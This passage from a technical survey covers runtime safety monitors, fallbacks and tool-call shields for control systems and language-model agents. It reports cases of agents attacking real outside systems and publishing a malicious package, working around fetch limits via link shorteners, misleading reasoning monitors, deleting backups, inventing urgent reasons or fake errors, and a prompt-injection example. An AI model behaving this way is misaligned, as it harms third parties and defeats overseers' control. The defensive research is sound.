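### Setting the switching threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. An engineer collects cases with known answers, sorts the model's errors on them by size, and picks a margin that covers most of those errors. With 99 cases and a target of 95 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the margin. This holds for any model, but a worse model gets a wider margin.

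The 95 per cent guarantee applies to the average over cases like those in the calibration data, not to every situation. If nine cases in ten are easy and the margin always covers them, it can fail in half of the hard cases and still reach 95 per cent overall. The hard cases may be the ones that matter for a safety monitor.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use the method to decide when a learned fallback should take over. A neural network estimates a value *V* for each state, which is positive if the fallback could keep the system safe from there. The network may be too optimistic, so they ran the fallback from 10,000 states and recorded by how much *V* overestimated the result. The monitor lets the main policy act only if

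*V*(predicted next state) − *q* > 0,

where *q* is a margin that covers 94 per cent of these errors.

They tested this on a simulated car with ten state variables that overtakes another car while a third approaches. The main policy does nothing to avoid the other cars. They trained five pairs of a value network and a fallback, differing only in their random starting points, and ran each pair 50 times. The last row is for all five pairs used together. In that case, the main policy acts if any of the five margins allows it, and otherwise the fallback with the best lower bound takes over.

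| Safety filter | Margin *q* | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Pair 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Pair 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Pair 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Pair 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Pair 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five together | – | 4% |

The pair with the widest margin did worst. Tabbara and colleagues think that its monitor switched too early, while the other cars were still far away. The fallback had trained mostly in situations where danger was close, so switching early put it in states that were rare in its training. A larger margin is always safer when the fallback has been proven safe, but not when the fallback is an unverified network.

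### When a new threshold changes the data

Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration data with a monitor that switched at *V* = 0, but the finished monitor switches at *V* = *q*. Because it hands over earlier, the car visits different states from those in the calibration data, and the 94 per cent figure is no longer proven. Even if it were, it would apply to one state at a time, not to a whole run, which can last 200 steps.

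After fixing the threshold, engineers calibrate a second time by running the complete system from new random starting states and counting the runs that end in a violation. If 2 runs in 50 fail, for example, they can be 95 per cent confident that the system is safe in at least 88 per cent of runs. This is an ordinary statistical bound on whole runs under the policy that will be in use, and they have to repeat the runs if they change the threshold again.

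*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a calibrated margin can fail. In its example, a state *x* starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that a command *u* changes *x* at the rate *u*, but the true rate is −(1 + *x*)*u*, so every command moves *x* opposite to the predicted direction. The calibration policy always gives the same negative command, which happens to push *x* up, away from the limit, so every run is safe.

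Suppose that command is −1, each run lasts one second and the margin should cover 90 per cent of runs. The calibrated bound on the model's error is then about 6.2. A safety filter with this margin and *k* = 1 requires *u* to be at least 6.2 − *x*. According to the model, this pushes *x* strongly upwards, but it actually pushes *x* down, and every run breaks the safety limit within 0.14 seconds. The margin fails because the model's error grows with the size of the command, and the calibration data contained no commands this large.

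The margin determines the policy, the policy determines which errors occur, and the errors determine the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this circular dependence by changing the policy in small steps. They calculate how much each change could increase the model's error and widen the margin to cover that increase before the new policy runs. Then they collect new data and repeat.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the records of a policy already known to be safe. If a new policy would choose some action three times as often as the safe one, each recorded use of that action counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method then limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one, so that the estimated risk, plus an allowance for limited data, stays within a tolerance chosen by the user. This corrects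 for the change in the policy's own choices, but it assumes that the environment itself stays the same. (A later section covers risk calibration for language models.)

A shield can avoid part of the problem by calibrating each state separately. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals describe how often the network misreads a given state, which doesn't change when a new policy visits that state more often. They compared their method with a conformal shield on TaxiNet, using a different set of perception data. With each method set for the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, while theirs failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. The test didn't include a change of policy, so it shows how cautious each method is but not how well it works on new data.

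### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these methods rely on the current situation resembling one that engineers have modelled or measured. An obvious addition is a detector that flags inputs that look unlike the training data, so that the fallback can take over when the main policy reaches the limits of its competence.

Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, because they have plenty of familiar inputs to test it on. They can't measure in the same way how many unfamiliar inputs it misses, because nobody has collected the ones that matter. The betting monitors have the same imbalance. Their false-alarm rate is proven to be at most 5 per cent, but detection ranged from none to all of the runs in the table above. When Giacobbe and colleagues changed the dynamics for 16 pairs of neural policies and certificates, the better strategy raised an alarm in 43 per cent of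 runs, and the simpler one in about 11 per cent. These figures are alarm rates rather than exact detection rates, because the tests required only that the certificate not rise on average, and some of the changes may not have violated that condition.

A network's own confidence doesn't solve the problem either, for the reasons given earlier. Scarbro and Mangal cite evidence that confidence estimates become less reliable as conditions move away from the training data, which is when monitoring depends on them most.

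Familiarity is also an unreliable guide to safety. A car that has never encountered a purple lorry may still brake for it correctly, while a one-pixel change that a person would not notice can completely alter a network's output. The set of familiar-looking situations can therefore exclude many where the policy is safe, or include many where it is unsafe.

A detector is useful only if the policy that takes over can handle the unfamiliar situation. In the overtaking test, Pair 2 handed control early and often to a fallback that was apparently less familiar with those states than with real emergencies. A designer who adds a detector for the main policy therefore also has to check the fallback in the situations where it would take over. A proof over a region of states can cover situations that never appeared in training, but a learned fallback without such a proof may need its own detector.

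## Which premises of the safety argument hold for language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by making tool calls, which are structured requests that act on outside software, such as making a booking or changing a database. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next. The proof behind the Simplex architecture doesn't depend on physics, so it covers such an agent whenever the proof's six premises hold. They come close to holding when the agent works in a closed system that engineers can simulate and know how to restore. Most of them fail when the agent has broad access to the internet or to a company's software. The hardest premise to satisfy is that there is a fallback policy that keeps the system safe.

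### Starting from a safe state

The proof requires the system to start in the fallback's certified region. For an agent, this means that nothing is wrong with its accounts, permissions and connections when the task begins. Engineers can arrange this by giving the agent an isolated computer with nothing of value on it, provided the computer really is isolated.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target machine and were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the condition that was supposed to make the tests safe was missing from the start.

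Sometimes an agent gets a task because something has already gone wrong. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a simulated power network in which some lines are overloaded and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. At each of eight steps, a language model may propose up to three actions, and a monitor accepts or rejects each one. The table compares several rules for the monitor, with 21 runs per rule.

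| What the monitor requires | Runs that ended all overloads |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no monitor) | 1 |
| The action ends every overload at once | 0 |
| The total overload rises by at most 5 per cent | 9 |
| No further line becomes overloaded | 20 |
| No further line becomes overloaded, and no existing overload grows by more than about 5 per cent | 21 |

The second rule accepts only safe states, so it blocks every multi-step repair at its first step. The rule about the total fails because the total can fall while one line gets worse. If two overloads of 10 become 19 and 0.1, the total drops from 20 to 19.1, but one line's overload nearly doubles. Accepting such an action also ends the search for a better one at that step. The gap was smaller on the full set of 24 scenarios, where the rule about the total succeeded in 96 of 120 runs and the last rule in all 120.

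Zhou and colleagues thus replace "stay in the safe set" with "don't make things worse". They prove that under the last rule no further line becomes overloaded, whatever the model proposes. The limit on existing overloads is looser, since eight accepted actions could together worsen one by about 48 per cent. There is also no fallback policy, so nothing reduces the overloads if the model never proposes an acceptable action.

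### Stopping halfway through a database move

For most agents, the obvious fallback is to stop making tool calls. This resembles braking, but stopping leaves everything in whatever state the last call produced, while customers and other programs keep acting.

Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's customer database to a new server. The shop takes 300 orders an hour through its website and 300 through its phone app. The agent first copies the database, and a program keeps the copy up to date until the agent starts redirecting traffic. The agent then redirects the website and the app to the copy, one after the other, and finally deletes the original.

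| Where the agent stops | What happens next | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| While copying | Customers keep using the original | Delete the unfinished copy |
| After redirecting only the website | Website orders go to the copy and app orders to the original | Redirect the website and move its new orders to the original |
| After redirecting both | All new orders go to the copy | Redirect both and move the new orders to the original |
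| After deleting the original | The shop depends on the copy | Impossible without a separate backup |

Stopping is harmless in the first and third rows. In the second row, each database is missing 300 orders after an hour, and the shop may have sold the same goods twice.

A better fallback is a routine that switches the website and the app back to the original and transfers any orders that only the copy has. Engineers can write and test it before the move. Its certified region is the set of states where the original is intact and the new orders are still readable. As with the car, the Simplex rule has the monitor allow a call only if the routine could still recover afterwards. The monitor therefore allows copying and redirecting but blocks deleting the original.

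The last reversible step limits how late the monitor can act, as braking distance does for a vehicle. The monitor has to act before the deletion, because afterwards even a perfect routine cannot return to the original. A second fallback could let the agent finish the job. If a comparison shows that the copy holds every record, and the copy has a tested backup of its own, the shop can recover without the original, so the monitor can allow the deletion.

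The point of no return may also come earlier than it seems. If the agent schedules the original for deletion overnight and the routine can't cancel this, the scheduling call is the irreversible step. A monitor that checked only for immediate damage would allow it, like the monitor that let the car accelerate up to the wall.

An agent can destroy its fallback without touching the live data. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free space on a nearly full backup disk. The agent assumes that a folder named "active" contains backups still in progress and empties it, which deletes the database's only restore points. The command is valid, the agent has permission to run it, and the database keeps working. When a disk fails, the lost data cannot be restored.

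Engineers can build the routine for the shop because they know the task beforehand. An agent allowed to use any of a company's programs would need a tested recovery for every combination of steps it might leave half finished.

Designers also cannot rely on the agent to stop itself. In one incident Anthropic describes, a model ended its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript. In another incident, a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

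### Rollback, transactions and human takeover

Databases offer the strongest way to undo an agent's work. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The fallback can cancel the transaction at any step until the agent commits it, making the changes final. For changes inside a single database, this comes close to a verified fallback.

A transaction covers only the systems that take part in it, which normally excludes a card payment at a bank or an email to a customer. For these, the fallback needs a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, which makes up for a call without undoing it. A correction can't reverse the disclosure if a customer has already read somebody else's medical results. Long transactions can also keep other users from changing the same records, so transactions suit changes that take seconds better than those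 that take hours.

Rollback returns a system to a saved earlier state. It works well for files that only the agent uses, but other users keep changing a shared system after the state is saved. If the shop restores its database to its state an hour earlier, it loses 600 orders that had nothing to do with the agent's mistake. Rollback also lets the harm happen first. Zhou and colleagues contrast their check, which comes before an action, with an earlier design, Grid-Agent, which applies an action and then reverts it if the result is bad. On a real power network, lines could overload before the reversal.

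Human takeover is the natural fallback for situations nobody foresaw. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing language models that advise industrial plant operators. In it, "hold", "verify" and "escalate" are valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. One test case requires the model to escalate instead of operating the plant directly.

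But a person takes time to respond, and the system has to stay safe until then. He and Yu assume, but have not measured, that an on-call reviewer takes more than 12 minutes to answer half of all requests and more than 45 minutes to answer one in twenty. If the shop's agent paused halfway through the redirection, each database would lack 60 orders after 12 minutes and 225 after 45. He and Yu also warn that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly.

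Human takeover is therefore safe only when the system can safely wait for a person to respond. In the shop, the monitor could run the recovery routine first and call a person afterwards. Some systems instead hand the task to a weaker model, an approach discussed in the section on routing.

### Reading the state and predicting the next one

A car's state can be described by two numbers, while a language-model agent's state includes files, permissions, the contents of remote databases and whatever other people are doing to them. The agent sees only what its tools return. A monitor with its own access may see more, but rarely the whole state.

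The September disclosure shows that an agent can badly misread its situation. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual tool results without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

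In a case Anthropic calls biased reasoning, the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. Such errors are harder to handle than ordinary sensor noise because they are skewed toward whatever lets the task continue. A monitor should therefore not take its reading of the state from the agent.

The problem is less frequent in newer models but has not disappeared. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

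A monitor can predict the next state when it can try an action on a copy of the system first. Before each action runs, SiLR's monitor copies the network simulator, applies the action to the copy and calculates the load on every line. A rejected action never reaches the live system. Each check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds, far less time than the language model needs to propose an action.

The proof requires the live system to behave exactly as the copy did. This held in the experiments because the "live" network was the same deterministic simulator. A real network has changing demand and imperfect meters, so the guarantee could fail there, as it did for the delivery robot when its wheels slipped. Zhou and colleagues expect the method to work wherever tools allow an exact trial run. This could include many database changes, but not a message to another organisation, because nobody can simulate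 exactly how its staff will act on the message.

A simulation also gives the monitor a complete state to read. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the monitors read a model of a rescue mission that includes casualties, landing zones and planned routes. The paper argues for monitoring in simulation first, because its advantages disappear when the monitor is attached to a system already in use.

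### Intervening before the call runs

Timing requirements are easier to meet for most agents than for moving machines. A car keeps moving while its monitor calculates, but a tool call does nothing until the monitor lets it run. He and Yu use this time to have a panel of language models vote on each proposed change to a company's cloud systems. The panel has two, four or seven models depending on the change's risk score, which is based partly on how hard the change is to reverse. The typical delay ranges from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which is too long for a moving car but usually acceptable for a firewall change.

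The system may still change between the check and the call. Someone might delete the shop's backup just after the monitor confirms that it exists. He and Yu therefore tie every approval to a numbered version of the affected resources. If the number has changed by the time the call is due to run, the approval is void and the panel has to vote again.

Some checks are also impossible until late in the task. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A check of the plan can reject a visit during rest hours, but only a later observation can show that a clinical procedure is taking place in one room, and the robot's speed can be checked only while it moves. The paper argues that a safe agent therefore needs separate checks of its instructions, its surroundings and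 its movements. The agent in the shop also needs separate checks, because its instructions show whether the owner wants the original deleted, but only a check just before the deletion can show whether the copy is complete.

Reviewing records afterwards can't replace an intervention. The runs in Anthropic's September disclosure each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident from January 2026, which was discovered in August.

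Anthropic has since added monitors that act while the agent runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that blocks a dangerous action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later reported that the new monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour in the incidents. Monitoring during the run addresses the timing problem, but the fallback is still to stop the task, which in the shop's case is harmless only at some steps.

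### Agents that work around restrictions

Simplex also requires that the unverified policy can't interfere with the monitor or the fallback. A steering policy can at worst give bad commands, but an agent with general tools can look for another way to get the same result when it is blocked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples from real websites and servers. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached data behind a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in the web-fetching tool. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The link shorteners show a general weakness of checks on the text of a request, since a shortened address doesn't reveal where it leads.

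Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the workarounds to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. Cutting access rules out some useful tests, but it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising every workaround.

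An agent can also mislead a monitor without tampering with it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated and concluded that no real harm was taking place. In SiLR, by contrast, the verdict depends only on the simulator's response to the proposed action. The proof about new overloads therefore holds even if an attacker rewrites the model's instructions and everything it reads, as long as the attacker can't alter the simulator, the verifier or the tools.

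An agent's written refusal is also an unreliable guide to what it will do. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o. In one task, an agent wrote that deleting a patient's record would be unethical and illegal, then read the file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. A monitor that relied on the refusal would have missed the attempt, but one that checked the tool calls could have blocked it.

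When the monitor is also a language model, it may miss the same problems the agent misses. In He and Yu's tests, a model checking its own proposed changes approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe ones. A panel whose members all used the same kind of model approved 21 per cent, while a panel of different models with different roles approved 0.3 per cent. The mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4 per cent in a stress test that made its members' errors coincide as far as possible. The scenarios came from templates rather than real operations, so the comparison between panels is more informative than the exact rates.

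### Writing down what counts as harm

The car's constraint is a single inequality, but whether a tool call does harm often depends on why someone wanted it and on the circumstances. For example, deleting a folder of old backups is routine if newer ones exist but disastrous otherwise.

Rules about the form of a request miss much of this. He and Yu wrote a set of fixed rules that, for example, blocked the deletion of a storage volume without a backup tag. These rules wrongly rejected only 2.1 per cent of safe changes, but they let through 34.7 per cent of unsafe ones. They covered the request and its labels, not the evidence for making it. (The next section covers systems that check tool calls against written rules in more detail.)

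Sometimes the designers leave out a constraint entirely, so the monitor can't enforce it. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in September, none of the instructions stated which systems were part of the exercise. From the exercise network, one model could reach a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model correctly recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

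Limits on authority are easier to write than a definition of harm. Misra and colleagues give a model one of three levels of authority: to advise, to propose actions for a person to approve, or to act within fixed limits. The level may fall during a task, such as when a sensor becomes unreliable, but a model's stated need for more authority can't raise it. A proposal that exceeds the model's level fails, even if it would have been useful. This rule wouldn't have saved the backups, though, because the agent involved stayed within its permissions.

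### Keeping the structure with or without the guarantee

Researchers disagree about how much of the original argument survives these difficulties. Much of the disagreement comes from the systems they have in mind.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda that includes a Simplex layer around machines, such as drones and self-driving cars, that use large language and vision models. The fallback is a verified controller, as in earlier designs, so using a language model doesn't weaken that premise. The difficulty is in reading the state, because the models also help build the description of the surroundings that other components rely on. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into that description.

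Grosvenor and colleagues also think the pattern carries over. In GURU, learned agents are the unverified policy, and a rules engine chooses between them and a validated component, such as a solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. This works for questions that a validated program can answer, but no such program exists for deciding whether a folder of backups is still important.

Bensalem and colleagues keep the layered structure but replace proofs with probabilities. Each of their three checks guarantees its result with a stated probability if the previous check worked. If each works in at least 99 per cent of tasks, all three work in at least 97 per cent, however their failures are related, which still allows 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. They also list unsolved problems, including how to estimate these probabilities from an agent's records, where events aren't independent, and how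 to keep the estimates valid as conditions change. Their fallback is to restrict the plan or hand over to a person, so it has the same limits as human takeover elsewhere.

Other papers claim less. Misra and colleagues state that ADMITBench "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of runtime assurance, because it tests proposed actions and doesn't control a plant. The system by He and Yu controls what runs, and its gate can prove that the required panel voted and approved a change, but the safety of that change remains probabilistic. Yu and colleagues describe how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to language-model agents as an open question.

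Bensalem and colleagues argue that shields need a known model of how actions affect safety, and that the environments of language-model agents inherently lack one. The second claim is too broad, because closed systems can have such a model. SiLR has one, and its monitor's guarantee holds whatever the language model outputs, although so far only on a simulated network.

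## Shields around the tool calls of language-model agents

A shield around a language-model agent checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. It can guarantee that the agent's calls follow those rules, but only if the rules match the company's instructions and the shield reads the situation correctly. Both conditions are harder to meet than for the water tank. That shield received its rule as a formula and the water level as a number, whereas travel policies, customer requests and many tool results are ordinary text.

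Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use language models to translate this text and leave the verdict on each call to conventional software.

### From a travel manual to formal rules

In their running example, an agent has to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company's manual has three rules:

1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Don't fly if the distance is under 500 kilometres.
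3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

A language model translates the manual once, and the result serves every later task under that manual. The rule about checking the distance becomes

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W (distance checked).

W means "weak until". It forbids bookings until the distance check happens, and for the whole task if it never happens. The ban on short flights becomes

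G(distance under 500 km → G ¬(flight booked)).

An agent could satisfy both formulas by doing nothing, so the translation adds a duty to finish the job:

F(train booking confirmed ∨ flight booking confirmed).

The water-tank shield couldn't enforce a rule of this form, because a half-empty tank could always fill up later. But a tool-using agent has to end its task with a call named "done", and the shield can refuse that call until a booking has succeeded. The shield also tracks each route separately, since a short distance on one route would otherwise ban flights on every other route.

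The business-class rule concerns the details of a call rather than the order of calls. The translator writes it as a constraint on the booking's fields. If the class is "business", the task record must show both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then check a proposed booking and suggest a corrected one.

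Three language-model agents produce the translation. A translator writes the rules, and an evaluator reads the manual and writes sample sequences of calls, marking each as compliant or not. An ordinary program applies the rules to the samples and reports every result that differs from the evaluator's mark. The translator then corrects the rules or contests the mark, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disputes by consulting the manual. The loop ends when the results match the marks or after a fixed number of rounds.

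As with the shields described earlier, a program turns the temporal rules into a game, solves the game once and marks the unsafe calls at every stage of a task. MENTOR's solution also marks the calls that make progress towards an unfinished duty.

### From request to booking

Before the agent's first call, a second language model, called the labeler, turns the request into a structured record: Toronto to Chicago, business class, no urgent reason. It also assigns labels to free-text results while the task runs. In the example, the agent makes five calls:

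| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Try another booking | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Check the distance | Allowed | The labeler records 700 km as "500 km or more" |
| Book a business-class flight | Blocked | No urgent reason, so book the same flight in economy |
| Book an economy flight | Allowed | The booking succeeds, so the agent may finish |

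If a call is safe but makes no progress, the shield runs it and adds a reminder of the unfinished duty, together with a useful next call.

The record of the original request matters because agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason to get a business-class seat. MENTOR accepts an urgent reason only if the user gave one.

### Giving advice as text or changing token probabilities

MENTOR can return its verdict as text that gives the agent the rule it would have broken and a call that would be allowed instead. This works with any model, but the agent may ignore the advice. In one test, Llama 3.1, a small open model, tried to give a patient milk without first checking what food was in stock. The shield blocked the call and told the agent to check the inventory. The agent made other calls, tried again to give the milk, and ended the run with the patient untreated.

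Alternatively, the shield can intervene while the model writes the call. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one according to a list of probabilities. The shield sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to forbidden tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful calls.

In an invented example, the agent has not yet checked the distance, and its next token has a probability of 0.7 of starting a booking, 0.2 of starting the distance check and 0.1 of starting something harmless. The shield cuts the booking's probability to zero and, at the strength used in the tests, adds 0.5 to that of the distance check. After rescaling, the distance check has a probability of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The boost grows each time the agent puts off the useful call. With this method, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese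 and treated the patient.

The shield still checks the finished call, because it masks each field separately and two acceptable values can form a forbidden combination. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, and engineers have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls.

### Results when all five runs must succeed

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This measure is strict, since an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of independent runs will succeed in all five only 59 per cent of the time. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 mini, first without a shield and then with MENTOR's text advice.

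| Tasks | At least one run succeeds | Average run succeeds | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 73% → 70% | 47% → 65% | 34% → 61% |
| Operations | 81% → 85% | 72% → 82% | 62% → 77% |
| Retail | 61% → 63% | 39% → 53% | 21% → 40% |
| Patient care | 95% → 86% | 71% → 77% | 49% → 63% |

The share of tasks the agent solved at least once hardly rose, and in two domains it fell. The shield therefore mostly helped the agent solve tasks more consistently, rather than solve new ones.

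Weaker models could gain much more. In the healthcare domain of another benchmark, Llama 3.1 rose from 0 to 85 per cent with text advice and to 59 per cent with masking. The stronger Qwen3.6 had less room to improve and rose from 87 to 92 per cent with text advice. On the airline tasks, masking helped Llama more, with 57 per cent against 36 per cent for text advice.

Some of the gains are uncertain because the scores without a shield vary between comparisons. On the retail tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 21 per cent without a shield in the main results but 39 per cent in an appendix, where the shielded agent scored 40 per cent.

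Ordinary scores can also miss violations. In a third benchmark, agents had to look up a patient's details and then register the patient, but the scoring program didn't read the fields of the calls. Among the runs it counted as successful, 68 per cent of those by unshielded Qwen3 contained a registration that contradicted the agent's lookups, compared with none of those with text advice.

### Agents that repeat blocked calls

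A refusal without advice leaves the task unchanged, so the blocked call may still look like the best next step to the agent. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation when an agent starts a payment above a set amount. Anand and colleagues used their own translation loop to write AgentSpec rules for a task in which a user wanted a business-class seat against company policy. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and five runs ended without any flight.

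DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, explains its refusals, but the explanations don't help when they are wrong. In one run it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation. Its input also included only the calls that had run, so it had no record that it had already refused the same ones.

Agents recover more easily from a refusal when it indicates what to do next. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* tested a scripted planner in 400 simulated medical evacuations. The planner tried another destination if the monitor rejected one, and requested an approval if one was missing. The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and about 80 per cent of these still ended with a permitted delivery. In the 60 episodes that the planner abandoned, it could not reach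 any permitted destination. A language model might recover less often than a script written to use the monitor's reasons for refusing.

### Agents that invent excuses

An agent with no acceptable way forward may make things up. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) investigated this in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* after GPT-4o, working as a banking agent, responded to a user's threat by printing fake error messages. In their experiments, the agent had to help customers but couldn't carry out their requests. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

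In the first four set-ups, the agent invented no technical faults in 360 turns, although the workflow rules rejected 89 of its attempts. Instead, it referred the customer elsewhere, admitted to being an AI or revealed data from its instructions. The researchers count these as honest exits, though revealing data can also be harmful.

The researchers then closed these exits step by step. With most or all of them closed, the agent blamed invented faults in 6 of 8 sessions, each 60 turns long. In one case it described a delayed "hand-off" to a billing module that didn't exist. When the researchers supplied the correct billing data after three or more turns of fabrication, the agent ignored it. They tried each condition only once.

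The instructions had also permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at this strategy. The model fabricated nothing while it still had honest options, but the hints may have contributed to the later fabrication. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is in newer models.

A shield can create this situation itself. If every train and flight to Chicago is full, an agent that can't finish without a confirmed booking has no honest way to end the task. The formal duty therefore needs an alternative, such as "booking confirmed or nothing available". In the main tests, MENTOR stopped refusing "done" after 25 calls, which lets a stuck agent finish but means the duty isn't strictly guaranteed. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't detect a made-up excuse that the agent then gave the user.

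### Tracing what influenced a call

Some calls are dangerous only because of where their contents came from. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, can't express this because its rules check only the fields of each call. A language model can rewrite the rules after a call to reflect what has happened, but in Anand and colleagues' operations tests, this changed the same call from blocked to allowed only once in all the runs. On the business-class task, Progent's rules allowed economy, business or first class, so they accepted the forbidden booking.

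*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and results may have influenced each call. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email somebody outside the company. FORGE marks the document as untrusted and the file as secret, and passes each mark on to everything that may depend on that source. One rule blocks any external message that carries both marks. The same email would be harmless if it depended only on a public document, so a check of the email tool alone couldn't tell the two cases apart.

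Agents that run terminal commands pose a further problem, because a single command can run a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records which files the command reads and writes and what it tries to send. The changes become permanent only if they all comply with the rules. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory into the same file and repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical.

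Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two benchmarks of coding tasks, while wrongly blocking 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks through systems it can't trace, such as a database, and attacks that misuse permitted data flows. Tether can block all contact with an untraced system, but that also blocks legitimate uses.

### Predicting violations

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to warn an agent before it breaks a rule. The monitor represents each situation as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. A program counts how often one situation leads to another in recorded runs and uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe. If the chance is 0.86 and the required minimum is 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's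 prompt.

In simulated household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. A stricter version that stops the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warnings.

A formula gives the number of observations the method needs to keep the estimated probability within a chosen error. Wang and colleagues tested the method on self-driving software with only 30 runs per scenario, deliberately far below that number, so the error bound isn't guaranteed for those models. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't force the agent to act on a warning. The estimate also describes how the agent behaved without warnings, and the agent may behave differently once it receives them.

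The systems differ in what their rules can refer to and in what they guarantee:

| System | What the rules can refer to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current call and earlier results | The written response follows when a rule applies |
| Progent | The fields of the current call | Calls obey the current rules, which a language model may change |
| MENTOR | The order and fields of calls, and unfinished duties | Calls obey the formal rules if the labels are correct |
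| FORGE | Everything that may have influenced a call | No denied call runs if FORGE intercepts every relevant call and records every relevant influence |
| Tether | Files, network traffic and privileges | No forbidden effect becomes permanent if the tracing is correct |
| ProbGuard | Situations that are likely to follow | None for a single call when it only gives warnings |

### What refusals cost harmless tasks

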